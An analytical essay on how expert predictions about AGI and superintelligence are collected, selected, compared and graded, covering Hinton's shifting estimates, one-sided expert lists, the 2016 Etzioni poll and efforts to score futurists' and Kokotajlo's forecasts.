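| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | 2029–2044 |

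New evidence best explains Hinton's change in 2023, because he said what the evidence was. He said GPT-4 seemed to contain perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Many copies of a model could also learn from different data and then share everything they learned, which people can't do. GPT-4's answer to a puzzle he gave it had impressed him too. In the puzzle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. The answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

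The change in definition over the years, from AI in general to superintelligence, can't explain why Hinton's dates became earlier, because a harder event should come later. A change in his audience is a more plausible explanation, since he left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. But he had already told CBS "20 years or less" in March, while he still worked there.

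The interviewer's question matters more for the small differences. CBS also asked whether it was silly to think AGI could be five years away, and Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule that out. In May he gave 5 to 20 years in a written reply, then told NPR "maybe only five". In another 2023 interview, reposted by Technology Times, he wouldn't rule out "a year or two", or 100 years. A compiler could make Hinton look either alarmed or relaxed using only genuine quotations.

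Hinton's memory of his earlier view is less reliable than the record from 2015. In March 2023 he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. In May he said his earlier estimate had been "30 to 50 years or even longer". Longterm Wiki dates the 30–50 year estimate to 2019, although he didn't say in these interviews when he had held it. Counted from 2019, that range ends in 2069, a year before the earliest date he gave Bostrom. He may have come to expect AGI sooner after 2015, but only the 2015 remark was recorded at the time.

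Hinton's estimates moved much less after 2023 than the headlines suggest. His later estimate of 4 to 19 years was only one year lower at each end than his estimate two years earlier, so the implied dates had moved a year later, though PPC Land called the change "a significant acceleration". In the same interview, Hinton said there was a good chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, by 2035, which is near the middle of that range. Fortune reported the ten-year figure as a forecast for AGI with "humanlike cognitive abilities".

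The same substitution happened in August 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas, a moderator asked Hinton about AI that "vastly outsmarts humans", according to Worth. Hinton answered that most experts expected such AI in 5 to 20 years. MacDailyNews' *'Godfather of AI' warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), which relays a Forbes report on the talk, presents this as his prediction of AGI. He had given the same range as his own forecast in 2023, so compilers also need to check whose opinion he is reporting.

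### "Maybe a year"

On 16 September 2026, Hinton and other AI safety experts briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. When someone asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places the remark in the briefing. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) places it afterwards, in comments to reporters, and adds that nobody kept minutes.

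Hinton also said that predictions for superintelligence used to be 30 or 50 years, then 10 or 20, and that a lot of researchers were now saying "only a few years". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish news report, runs the two remarks together into one quotation, so that "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" directly follows the statement that researchers say superintelligence will come within a few years.

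Hinton gave no date of his own for superintelligence. The one year he mentioned was his estimate of how long lawmakers had left, and the few years were other people's forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2036 could also tell Congress that it has only a year, because laws take time to write and even longer to enforce. Strict coding gives this remark neither a minPY nor a maxIY. A compiler who works from the Turkish report could easily enter "Hinton, superintelligence, 2027", which would look like another dramatic change of mind next to his April 2025 estimate of 4 to 19 years.

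### Demis Hassabis and the rolling interval

Hassabis spoke at the same 2015 conference as Hinton. The New Yorker reports the limits he described in DeepMind's systems but gives no AGI date from him. His dates in the tables from the 2020s may all come from one 2025 statement that AGI was five to ten years away.

The years Hassabis means by "five to ten years" depend on when he says it. In 2025 it meant 2030 to 2035, and in 2026 it means 2031 to 2036. Giving the same interval in both years is not evidence that he now expects AGI later, because a person who is privately sure of 2033 can truthfully say "five to ten years" in any year from 2023 to 2028. The expected date must have moved only if someone repeats the interval for more than five years, since the first and last ranges then no longer overlap.

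A prediction is easier to check when it is a single number. Suppose two speakers are asked every five years when AGI will arrive. The first always says 2035, and the second always says "ten years away".

| Year of the interview | Fixed year | Rolling interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Twenty years away" (2035) | "Ten years away" (2025) |
| 2020 | "Fifteen years away" (2035) | "Ten years away" (2030) |
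| 2025 | "Ten years away" (2035) | "Ten years away" (2035) |

Suppose two speakers both say in 2025 that AGI is ten years away. In 2015, the first said it was twenty years away and the second said ten. The first speaker's predicted date has stayed at 2035, while the second's has moved from 2025 to 2035. This difference is lost in a collection that includes only the 2025 quotation from each. The year of a quotation matters too. If a compiler copies "ten years away" from 2015 without recording the year, a reader in 2025 will take it to mean 2035 instead of 2025.

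The second speaker may be sincere, like the forecaster who always expects AGI in twenty years, but she too needs evidence of progress to justify repeating her answer. Someone should ask her for it. If she can name it, as Hinton could in 2023, repeating the answer may be reasonable.

### Comparing statements across decades

Statements made decades apart are comparable only if they are about the same event, and people sometimes redefine the event once a machine gets close to it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, called describing the content of an image one of the most intellectually challenging things a machine could do, and expected the research needed to take at least twenty years. The New Yorker reports that Google announced a system that could caption pictures a month later. Poggio dismissed its captions as automatic associations without understanding. He may have been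 right, but a compiler now has two events, captioning and captioning with understanding, and a new date from Poggio for the second would not be a revision of his forecast for the first.

Comparing a speaker's statements also requires that they answer the same kind of question, and I. J. Good's changing dates did not. In 2015 Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, gave a 25% chance of AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never come. His answer is much easier to follow up, because an interviewer could ask him for the same two percentages today and calculate the change.

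We need a record of what AI systems could do when each person spoke to tell how much further progress the speaker was assuming. In 2015 DeepMind's system had mastered more than a dozen Atari games, but Hassabis said it still failed hopelessly at long-range planning, at tasks that required knowledge of the world, and at waiting for a reward, all of which a five-year-old might manage. Eight years later Hinton thought that GPT-4 had "sort of common sense knowledge about everything", so the lack of world knowledge had become a much smaller obstacle.

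Suppose a forecaster lists the remaining obstacles to AGI alongside her predicted date, then does so again ten years later. If researchers have overcome half of the original obstacles and her date is unchanged, she may have expected exactly this progress, or she may have found new obstacles to replace the old ones. Readers could tell which by comparing the two lists, but not from a table that gives only her name and two predicted dates.

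### Why these four

Legg and Kurzweil are easy to find in 2026 because their dates have stayed the same and are now close. Suppose that in 1999, 200 people had each picked a year from 2005 to 2104 at random, two people per year, and never changed their minds. By the end of 2026, 44 of them would have been wrong, and some would appear in lists of failed predictions. Another 146 would have picked 2032 or later, and few journalists would be interested in them. The remaining ten, who picked 2027 to 2031, would seem to have had foresight and held firm for 27 years, although they had only guessed.

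When people quote a speaker partly because their predicted date has stayed the same, that consistency is weak evidence of insight. This doesn't mean that Legg and Kurzweil guessed, and readers can judge the reasons Legg published.

Hinton and Hassabis are in this group for other reasons. Hinton is famous and changed his mind dramatically, which is more newsworthy than a scientist moving an estimate from 2060 to 2055. Hassabis runs one of the companies trying to build AGI, so interviewers keep asking him for a date. The four also know some of the same people. Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought, and Hinton and Kurzweil both worked for Google. Tenenbaum, who disagreed strongly with Legg in 2009, isn't included because he gave no date in the exchange under Legg's post.

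A fairer series would start from a list of people chosen before anyone knew how their forecasts would change. Kruel's interviews would work, even though he didn't choose people at random, because anyone could now ask the same people his questions again, word for word.

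## Lists that reach opposite conclusions from the same statements

A compiler who has already read the predictions can choose people to suit a conclusion. The MIRI collection is large enough that two compilers could each take a dozen genuine predictions from it and publish lists that contradict each other.

### Two lists from 58 predictions

In 2016 Armstrong counted the collection again, using AI Impacts' four groups of speakers and measuring how many years ahead each person's minimum probable year (minPY) was. Grace added his figures to her note on the mislabelled experts.

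| Speakers | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong gave only the percentages and called the data "incredibly sparse". The last column is therefore a reconstruction based on the smallest groups that would produce those percentages. It is probably close, since AI Impacts counts 59 predictions in groups of 13, 23, 14 and 9.

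So about 21 predictions put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, and about 13 put it more than 75 years ahead. One compiler could take a dozen of the 21 and call the list "AI within a generation". Another could take a dozen of the 13 and call it "Not in our lifetimes". Neither would have to misquote anyone, and neither would need the other 24 predictions. ("Not this century" would be a little too strong as a title, because a prediction made in 2005 for 2085 is also more than 75 years ahead.)

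Chance would almost never produce such lists. A dozen of the 58 predictions drawn at random would include, on average, about four predictions of 10 to 25 years and about three of more than 75 years. The odds against drawing only predictions of 10 to 25 years are about three million to one, and for only predictions of more than 75 years they are about 70 billion to one. If a dozen experts on a list all agree, either most of the field agrees or someone chose them because they agree.

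"Not in our lifetimes" could also wrongly include some speakers, because a minPY can be much later than the year in which the speaker expects AI. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, left one prediction off her chart because it was for the year 3012. The speaker made it in 2012, and exactly a thousand years sounds more like "within a thousand years" than a best guess. "AI within a generation" wouldn't have this problem, because someone who says AI will exist within 25 years belongs on it even if they expect AI in ten.

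Armstrong himself may be one of the 13, because of the prediction for 2207 that he later gave up.

### Three collections that include Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton appears in three collections with very different purposes, and readers' impressions of him will depend on which one they find. Boys Who Cried AI, the online catalogue of failed forecasts, includes his 2016 remark that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The campaign group PauseAI gives his range for the arrival of AGI, 2028 to 2053. CeSIA's *Expert Opinions*, an appendix to a textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, includes his warning that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from wanting to take control.

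Both collections also quote I. J. Good's 1965 paper. The catalogue quotes his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and marks it wrong, while CeSIA quotes a passage about an "intelligence explosion" as an academic's warning. At least eight people are in both collections.

| Collection | Rule for inclusion | Who could never appear | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys Who Cried AI | Stated: prominent people's dates for AGI, superintelligence, the singularity or mass job losses, if missed or still open | People whose forecasts came true; people who only said when AGI would not arrive | The purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication" |
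| PauseAI | Not stated; apparently one forecasting platform and famous scientists who think AGI could be near | Sceptics; people without a date | Past expert predictions were too optimistic |
| CeSIA | Not stated; apparently well-known people who expect very powerful AI or worry about it | People who think the whole idea is mistaken | The appendix is optional background |

The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits the catalogue to Patrick Grady. "Incorrect" is a strange word for it, because well over a third of its forecasts are still open. Its preface mentions only refuted and open forecasts, leaving no category for those that came true. Grady also applies the rule about dates loosely. In 2016 Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The catalogue dates this forecast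 to 2021 and counts it as a miss.

PauseAI's page lists only the Metaculus forecast, Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio, whose range is 2028 to 2043. It introduces both men as Turing Award winners. They shared the award with Yann LeCun, who isn't on the page and thinks human-level AI is much further off. Including him would have made the list much less uniform.

But PauseAI's conclusion hardly depends on the list. PauseAI recommends acting as if AGI could arrive in the next few months, which is sooner than any of its three entries suggests, because being wrong could mean human extinction. That argument would hold even if the chance of an early date were small. PauseAI also accepts that experts have often been too optimistic, which is what Grady's catalogue is meant to document.

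CeSIA includes LeCun, quoting him as saying that machines will certainly become smarter than humans in every domain, and that the only questions are when and how. LeCun's doubts are about when, so the quotation makes him sound as if he agrees with the others on the list. Readers who see a well-known sceptic there may wrongly conclude that the list includes the sceptical view.

The appendix has 29 people in all, of whom 14 are "AI experts", including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Almost none of the quotations mentions a date for AGI. They are about risk, so someone who cites the page as evidence that experts expect AGI soon is using it for something it doesn't contain. CeSIA does print survey results and platform forecasts on the same page, which gives readers a way to check the quotations. (It has 2049 for the date of high-level machine intelligence in the survey by Grace and colleagues,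 who published 2047.)

### Predictions that proved too slow

For now, a list of failed AGI predictions can contain only those that were too early. "AGI by 2020" failed when 2020 ended, but "no AGI before 2100" can't fail until somebody builds AGI. Suppose 50 people make each prediction and AGI arrives in 2040. Someone compiling a list in 2026 would find 50 failures, all by optimists, even though the sceptics would turn out to be wrong by 60 years and the optimists by only 20.

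Predictions of slow progress that have already failed must therefore be about something less than AGI. For example, Tomaso Poggio predicted that image captioning would take twenty years, a month before Google announced a system that did it. The 2022 AI Impacts survey contains more examples. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the surveyed researchers' answers about 32 milestones with what AI had done by 2023. AI had reached nine of them, all earlier than the researchers' median dates.

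ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on decided that it had reached five of the milestones. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. AI had already reached three other milestones when the researchers answered. They expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, though a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019.

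The count of nine milestones reached early and none late has the opposite bias from a list of failed AGI predictions. The researchers' earliest median for any of the 32 milestones was 2024, so in 2023 none of their dates could yet have proved too early. Better evidence against their forecasts is that, according to Alexander, they had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as they did. If their probabilities had been about right, roughly three of the 32 should have arrived that early. But one product was responsible for five of the nine, so these were far fewer than eight separate mistakes.

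A compiler can include predictions that were too pessimistic as well as too optimistic by covering more than AGI. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned online list, has 23 failed predictions about AI and automation, one per person. One of the 23 was too pessimistic. We can't tell from this how common such mistakes are, because Keenable describes the list as a curated sample, not a census.

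### Two lists about risk

In 2015 two bloggers published lists of AI researchers on opposite sides of the debate over whether AI is dangerous. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had warned that it might be very dangerous, but none of them was an AI researcher. Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, therefore turned to researchers' views in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He quoted Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, LeCun and Ng, none of whom sounded worried, and added a remark of his own.

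None of them gave a date for human-level AI either. Etzioni argued that a smart computer wouldn't necessarily have goals of its own. Ng said that most of the people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience, which is a different question from whether AI could become dangerous. Naam's title is a question about what AI researchers think, and he answered it with only one side's views, though he never claimed that all researchers agreed.

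Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with what he called a "counter-list". He had noticed that critics kept changing their objection. They first said that only cranks on the internet worried about AI, then, when famous scientists and businesspeople spoke up, that no real experts were worried. Popular Science, for example, had written that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future.

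Alexander stated his rules. People on his list had to work in AI or machine learning and be either highly cited professors at good universities or respected scientists at big companies. They also needed several strong statements in favour of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". He asked readers to tell him about anyone who didn't belong or whom he had missed. The result was exactly a dozen people:

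- Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook
- David McAllester
- Hans Moravec
- Shane Legg
- Steve Omohundro
- Murray Shanahan
- Marcus Hutter
- Jürgen Schmidhuber
- Richard Sutton
- Andrew Davison
- Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were both dead

The "and/or" in his rule combined two different opinions. Moravec expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and welcomed a future in which they took over. McAllester thought the singularity could be "incredibly dangerous" but wouldn't commit to a date, and repeated John McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years. Moravec is on the list mainly for his timeline and McAllester mainly for his concern, so a reader who skips the rule may think both men held both views.

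People can be concerned about AI without expecting AGI soon. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), two advocates of research on the risks wrote that they both expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted the research to start early because they thought the work would take several decades.

Alexander's evidence for Moravec and Shanahan was thin, since he relied on Amazon's descriptions of their books. He also left out the proviso about risk from Good's best-known sentence. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

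He didn't think the two lists showed a divided field. The sceptics he had read kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he agreed with them on both points. LeCun could have gone on either list, depending on which of his statements was quoted. LeCun had described questions about the singularity as remote enough to be material for science fiction. But when someone pressed him on this, he said that people should still think about the risk and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very distant.

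### "More than 25 years"

Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, then used a poll instead of a list. In March 2016 the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, apparently by choosing one of four answers.

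| Answer | Share | Fellows | Beyond 25 years or never | Expects it someday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | no | yes |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | no | yes |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | yes | yes |
| Never | 25% | 20 | yes | no |
| Total | 100% | 80 | 92.5% | 75% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline of his article in MIT Technology Review was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, the first person on Alexander's list, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

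Both headlines depend on the same 54 people, who answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni could count them with the 20 who said "never", and Dafoe and Russell could count them with the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years. Russell was one of the 54. He thought that AI might be an existential risk, and was surprised to find his answer used as evidence that it wasn't.

Etzioni's poll did not ask whether AI was a threat, but an earlier survey by Bostrom did. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of that survey's respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. More than half also gave a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. They could therefore have picked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll without changing their views. Dafoe and Russell compared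 Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

"Inevitable" would also have been an exaggeration, because a fellow who gave superintelligence a 60% chance of ever arriving might well have picked a date over "never". The answer "more than 25 years" has no upper limit, so it covers both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500. Because 113 of the 193 fellows didn't reply, the share of all fellows who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10% to 69%.

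Etzioni had an obvious interest in the outcome, since he had already argued publicly against worrying about AI. Dafoe was connected to the other side through the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The institute called Dafoe a research associate, but the note about him under the article mentions only Yale. In a response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should be based on data, but he didn't withdraw his reading of the poll.

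### "No expert believes this"

A one-sided list can be a good argument. If someone claims that no real expert worries about superintelligence, one who does is enough to refute the claim. A list compiled in response doesn't need to include experts who don't worry, because they aren't counterexamples.

One name is enough in theory to disprove a claim about all AI researchers, but it helps to have several in case a quotation is wrong or a critic disputes someone's expertise. Alexander's list still has eight researchers without the two dead men and the two whose entries rely on Amazon, which is enough to disprove the claim in Popular Science. Naam's list disproves the claim that all AI researchers are alarmed just as well.

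Neither list can show what most researchers think. If a field has 1,000 prominent researchers, a compiler can find a dozen worried ones whether 12 or 900 of them are worried. Grace (2017) makes this point about quotations in general in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. She could tell from quotations that concern about AI was no longer a fringe view, but she couldn't tell how opinion was distributed without knowing how many prominent researchers there were and which views were more likely to reach her.

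Grace had better evidence from a survey in which 355 machine-learning researchers divided 100% among possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from very good to very bad. Nearly four times as many people hadn't answered. The invitation mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered money, to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. Three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question about outcomes, so Grace guessed that they were a reasonable sample of people who publish at good venues.

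According to AI Impacts, the survey could settle whether the researchers who had spoken up were a loud minority or the visible part of a much larger group. Two thirds of respondents called the problem Russell had described at least moderately important, which suggests a larger group. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad, and so a 95% chance that it would not. A compiler could put this answer on either kind of list by quoting only one of the two numbers, and the quotation would be accurate.

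The same distinction applies to dates. A dozen serious researchers who expect AGI by 2030 are enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher does. To show that most researchers expect it by then, a compiler would have to start from a list of researchers and report what all of them said, including those who gave no date. Dafoe and Russell also used a single case well. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This proves that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens.

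### Checks for a reader

A reader can first check a list's inclusion rule, which the entries usually suggest if the compiler doesn't state it. The reader can then ask whether the rule would have admitted the person whose views most strongly contradict the list's conclusion. Alexander's rule openly excludes researchers who aren't worried, which is fine for a counter-list. If CeSIA follows a similar rule, its title should indicate this, because readers will take "Expert Opinions" to mean those of experts in general.

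A reader can next search by name for experts whose views the list leaves out. For PauseAI's page this takes a minute, since looking up who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio leads to LeCun. LeCun's entry in the CeSIA appendix shows why it also helps to check what a list reports its sceptics as saying. If the search finds nobody, the list may reflect a one-sided field.

The conclusion can also depend on which group is counted. By the reconstructed numbers in Armstrong's recount, seven AGI researchers predicted AI in 10 to 25 years and one in more than 75, whereas among people outside AI research and futurism, one gave the earlier range and four the later. Even within one profession the choice of people matters. Six of the other AI researchers gave the earlier range and five the later, so a compiler could find five of them to support either conclusion.

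A compiler's choice of whom to quote also affects how far apart two groups seem. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates only about five years earlier than the most optimistic people in the rest of AI. Among the least optimistic, the gap was at least sixty years. A compiler who quoted only the most optimistic people from both groups could report that the whole field agrees.

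It is better to count people than quotations, because one person can supply several. The second version of Keenable's list, which includes every missed prediction it found, has 44 predictions by 30 people. Musk made six of them, or about one in seven. People can also be counted more than once across articles. Alexander complained that the press kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and LeCun, and three articles that quote Ng are evidence of only one sceptic. Some of the dozen people on Alexander's own list also had ties to one another. Legg earned his doctorate at the Swiss institute where Hutter used to work, and Good worked with Turing during the war.

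## Grading collected predictions after their dates have passed

Many readers of a collection want to know who was right. Once a prediction's date has passed, a grader can compare it with what happened, and enough graded predictions from one person make a track record. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for track records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a study of them, but learned little of value.

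Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be graded, because anyone can look up the number. But a 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at something like chess. A grader who accepts chess can mark the forecast as right, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

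Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. The graders found two sources whose figures differed substantially, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and older.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right shows excellent calibration for someone who was 50% sure of each and terrible calibration for someone who was 90% sure. Finally, graders usually have no baseline. A forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only easy things, such as a world population above five billion in ten years. When a question has three fixed answers, random guesses are right a third of the time, so a grader can see whether an expert did better, but nobody knows how often random guesses about AGI would be right.

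### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a simpler study from the firm Arb Research. Karnofsky (2022) explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted the study to cover people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", googled the phrase and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

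Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their novels. Its researchers extracted predictions with text searches and by hand, and contractors helped to score the hundreds they found. Each prediction got two scores:

- Correctness was 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for clearly right.
- Difficulty was 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculation in line with a trend, 4 for something ahead of the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on.

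Multiplying the accuracy and difficulty ratings gives a "smartness" score from 0 to 10. A nearly correct prediction of something nobody expected gets 5 points, one more than a fully correct prediction of what experts already agreed on. The score therefore depends heavily on the difficulty rating, which requires the grader to judge how surprising an idea was in, say, 1964.

Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Karnofsky found many of them impressive. Clarke did about as well on less impressive predictions. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" but says he had no clear benchmark. He didn't ask Arb to score the writers' confidence because he cared more about whether they could make surprising predictions that came true.

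Arb offered readers $5 for each cell they got corrected, and some of the corrections show how much the scores depend on the scorer's judgment. Heinlein predicted that one electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change it to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was completely wrong, so the prediction had received all three possible scores. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions to 3, which took it out of the group he considered most impressive.

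Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, summarises a long review by the blogger Dan Luu, who disagreed with Karnofsky and Arb and thought the record of futurists was quite bad. Luu gives Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, while Karnofsky, going by two earlier assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, put him somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Some of this gap may come from grading different predictions, but the two grades would leave readers with very different ideas of whether to trust Kurzweil's date for AGI.

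### Scoring "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Spicer (2025) later used Arb's scales to grade the story's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Average correctness (0–2) |
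|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

Spicer reports an average of 1.43, slightly higher than his counts imply, and his own totals for the two middle columns are each one too low. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, so the average and the table may come from different versions. Either way, more than half of the predictions were completely right, including one about how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. (A reader noticed that Spicer had supported this verdict with a model that used only about a fourteenth of the predicted amount. A better example existed, so the verdict survived.)

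Kokotajlo scored higher than Asimov, whose average correctness in Arb's study was 0.82, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo one to three. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair for this reason. Kokotajlo's own average fell from 1.67 to 1.13 in two years, so we can't tell from these numbers how he would have done predicting 36 years ahead.

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, while Spicer spent roughly an hour and mostly trusted his intuition. He graded statements like "the hype is building", which Kokotajlo had written as part of a story, not as a forecast to be scored. A stricter grader might have left them out or called them ambiguous.

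### Language models as graders

Arb spent five of its eight person-weeks collecting the texts, but extracting and scoring the predictions was also slow. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, tried to automate those two steps with OpenAI's models, using a newspaper article in which Asimov makes predictions. His first model found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the article on different runs, even with the settings that should have made it most consistent. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17.

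In a typical run, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions. It missed two about birth rates, probably because Spicer had asked only for predictions about technology, and two about space, which it had probably merged with similar ones. Of the ten it found, it gave seven the same correctness score as Arb. But Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's scores, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. The sample is also very small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

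The results were worse for "What 2026 Looks Like". Spicer had a later model, o3-mini, grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without web access. On a scale from 0 to 2, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 points. By his counts, a grader who marked every prediction for those two years as right would have differed from him by only 0.47. The model also graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed.

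The model was more useful for finding predictions. Spicer had found 33, and the model listed 29, of which he accepted 23. Two of these were new to him, including one in a sentence containing the words "I predict". He thought web searches and several models working together might reduce the difference in correctness scores to about 0.2. These models are now old, so we can learn little from the results about how well current ones would do. Even a perfect match would only show that a model grades like Spicer, and another person might grade differently.

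### A list made before the outcomes

Arb and Spicer searched for predictions after the outcomes were known, when a grader can easily read too much foresight into an old sentence. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, instead collects predictions each year and grades them when they come due. Her *2025 in AI predictions* contains the grades for 2025 and new predictions running to 2050. She calls her collection a convenience sample and says she prefers specific predictions about the near future because they can be evaluated sooner. She also warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

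Taylor sorts predictions by the year in which they fall due, and she usually takes the end of a range. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's "five to twenty" years is therefore under 2045. Armstrong's midpoint rule would have put it at about 2037, which is closer to a best guess, but a grader can't call the prediction wrong until the whole range has passed. (Andrew Ng's "decades away or longer" is also under 2045, although it can't fail then.)

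Of the eleven predictions about 2025, Taylor graded one as correct, one as partly correct and nine as false to some degree. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. The ninth was her own guess that models would still fail at one kind of word puzzle. The correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. A reader thought one model could probably do the programming task on that list, but that wouldn't have changed the grade.

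The grades depend on how late a prediction can come true and still get credit. One forecaster expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to run on much smaller hardware by the third quarter of 2025. Such a model came out in the fourth quarter, and Taylor graded the prediction "False, but close". On Arb's scale it would probably have counted as a near miss, scoring 1 out of 2. Only one of the eleven entries gives a numerical probability that the prediction will come true, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, which gives a Brier score of 0.36.

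Readers disagreed most about Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense" and objected to counting lines of code because anyone can write a script that produces huge numbers of useless ones. A reader replied that lines are a natural measure of the amount of code. He looked at the transcript and thought that Amodei, who had been talking about jobs, probably meant economically useful code. Others had tested the claim on Anthropic's own code and found it false there too. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic had reached 90% by September 2026, a year late. A grader who picks that company and that measure could call the prediction a near miss.

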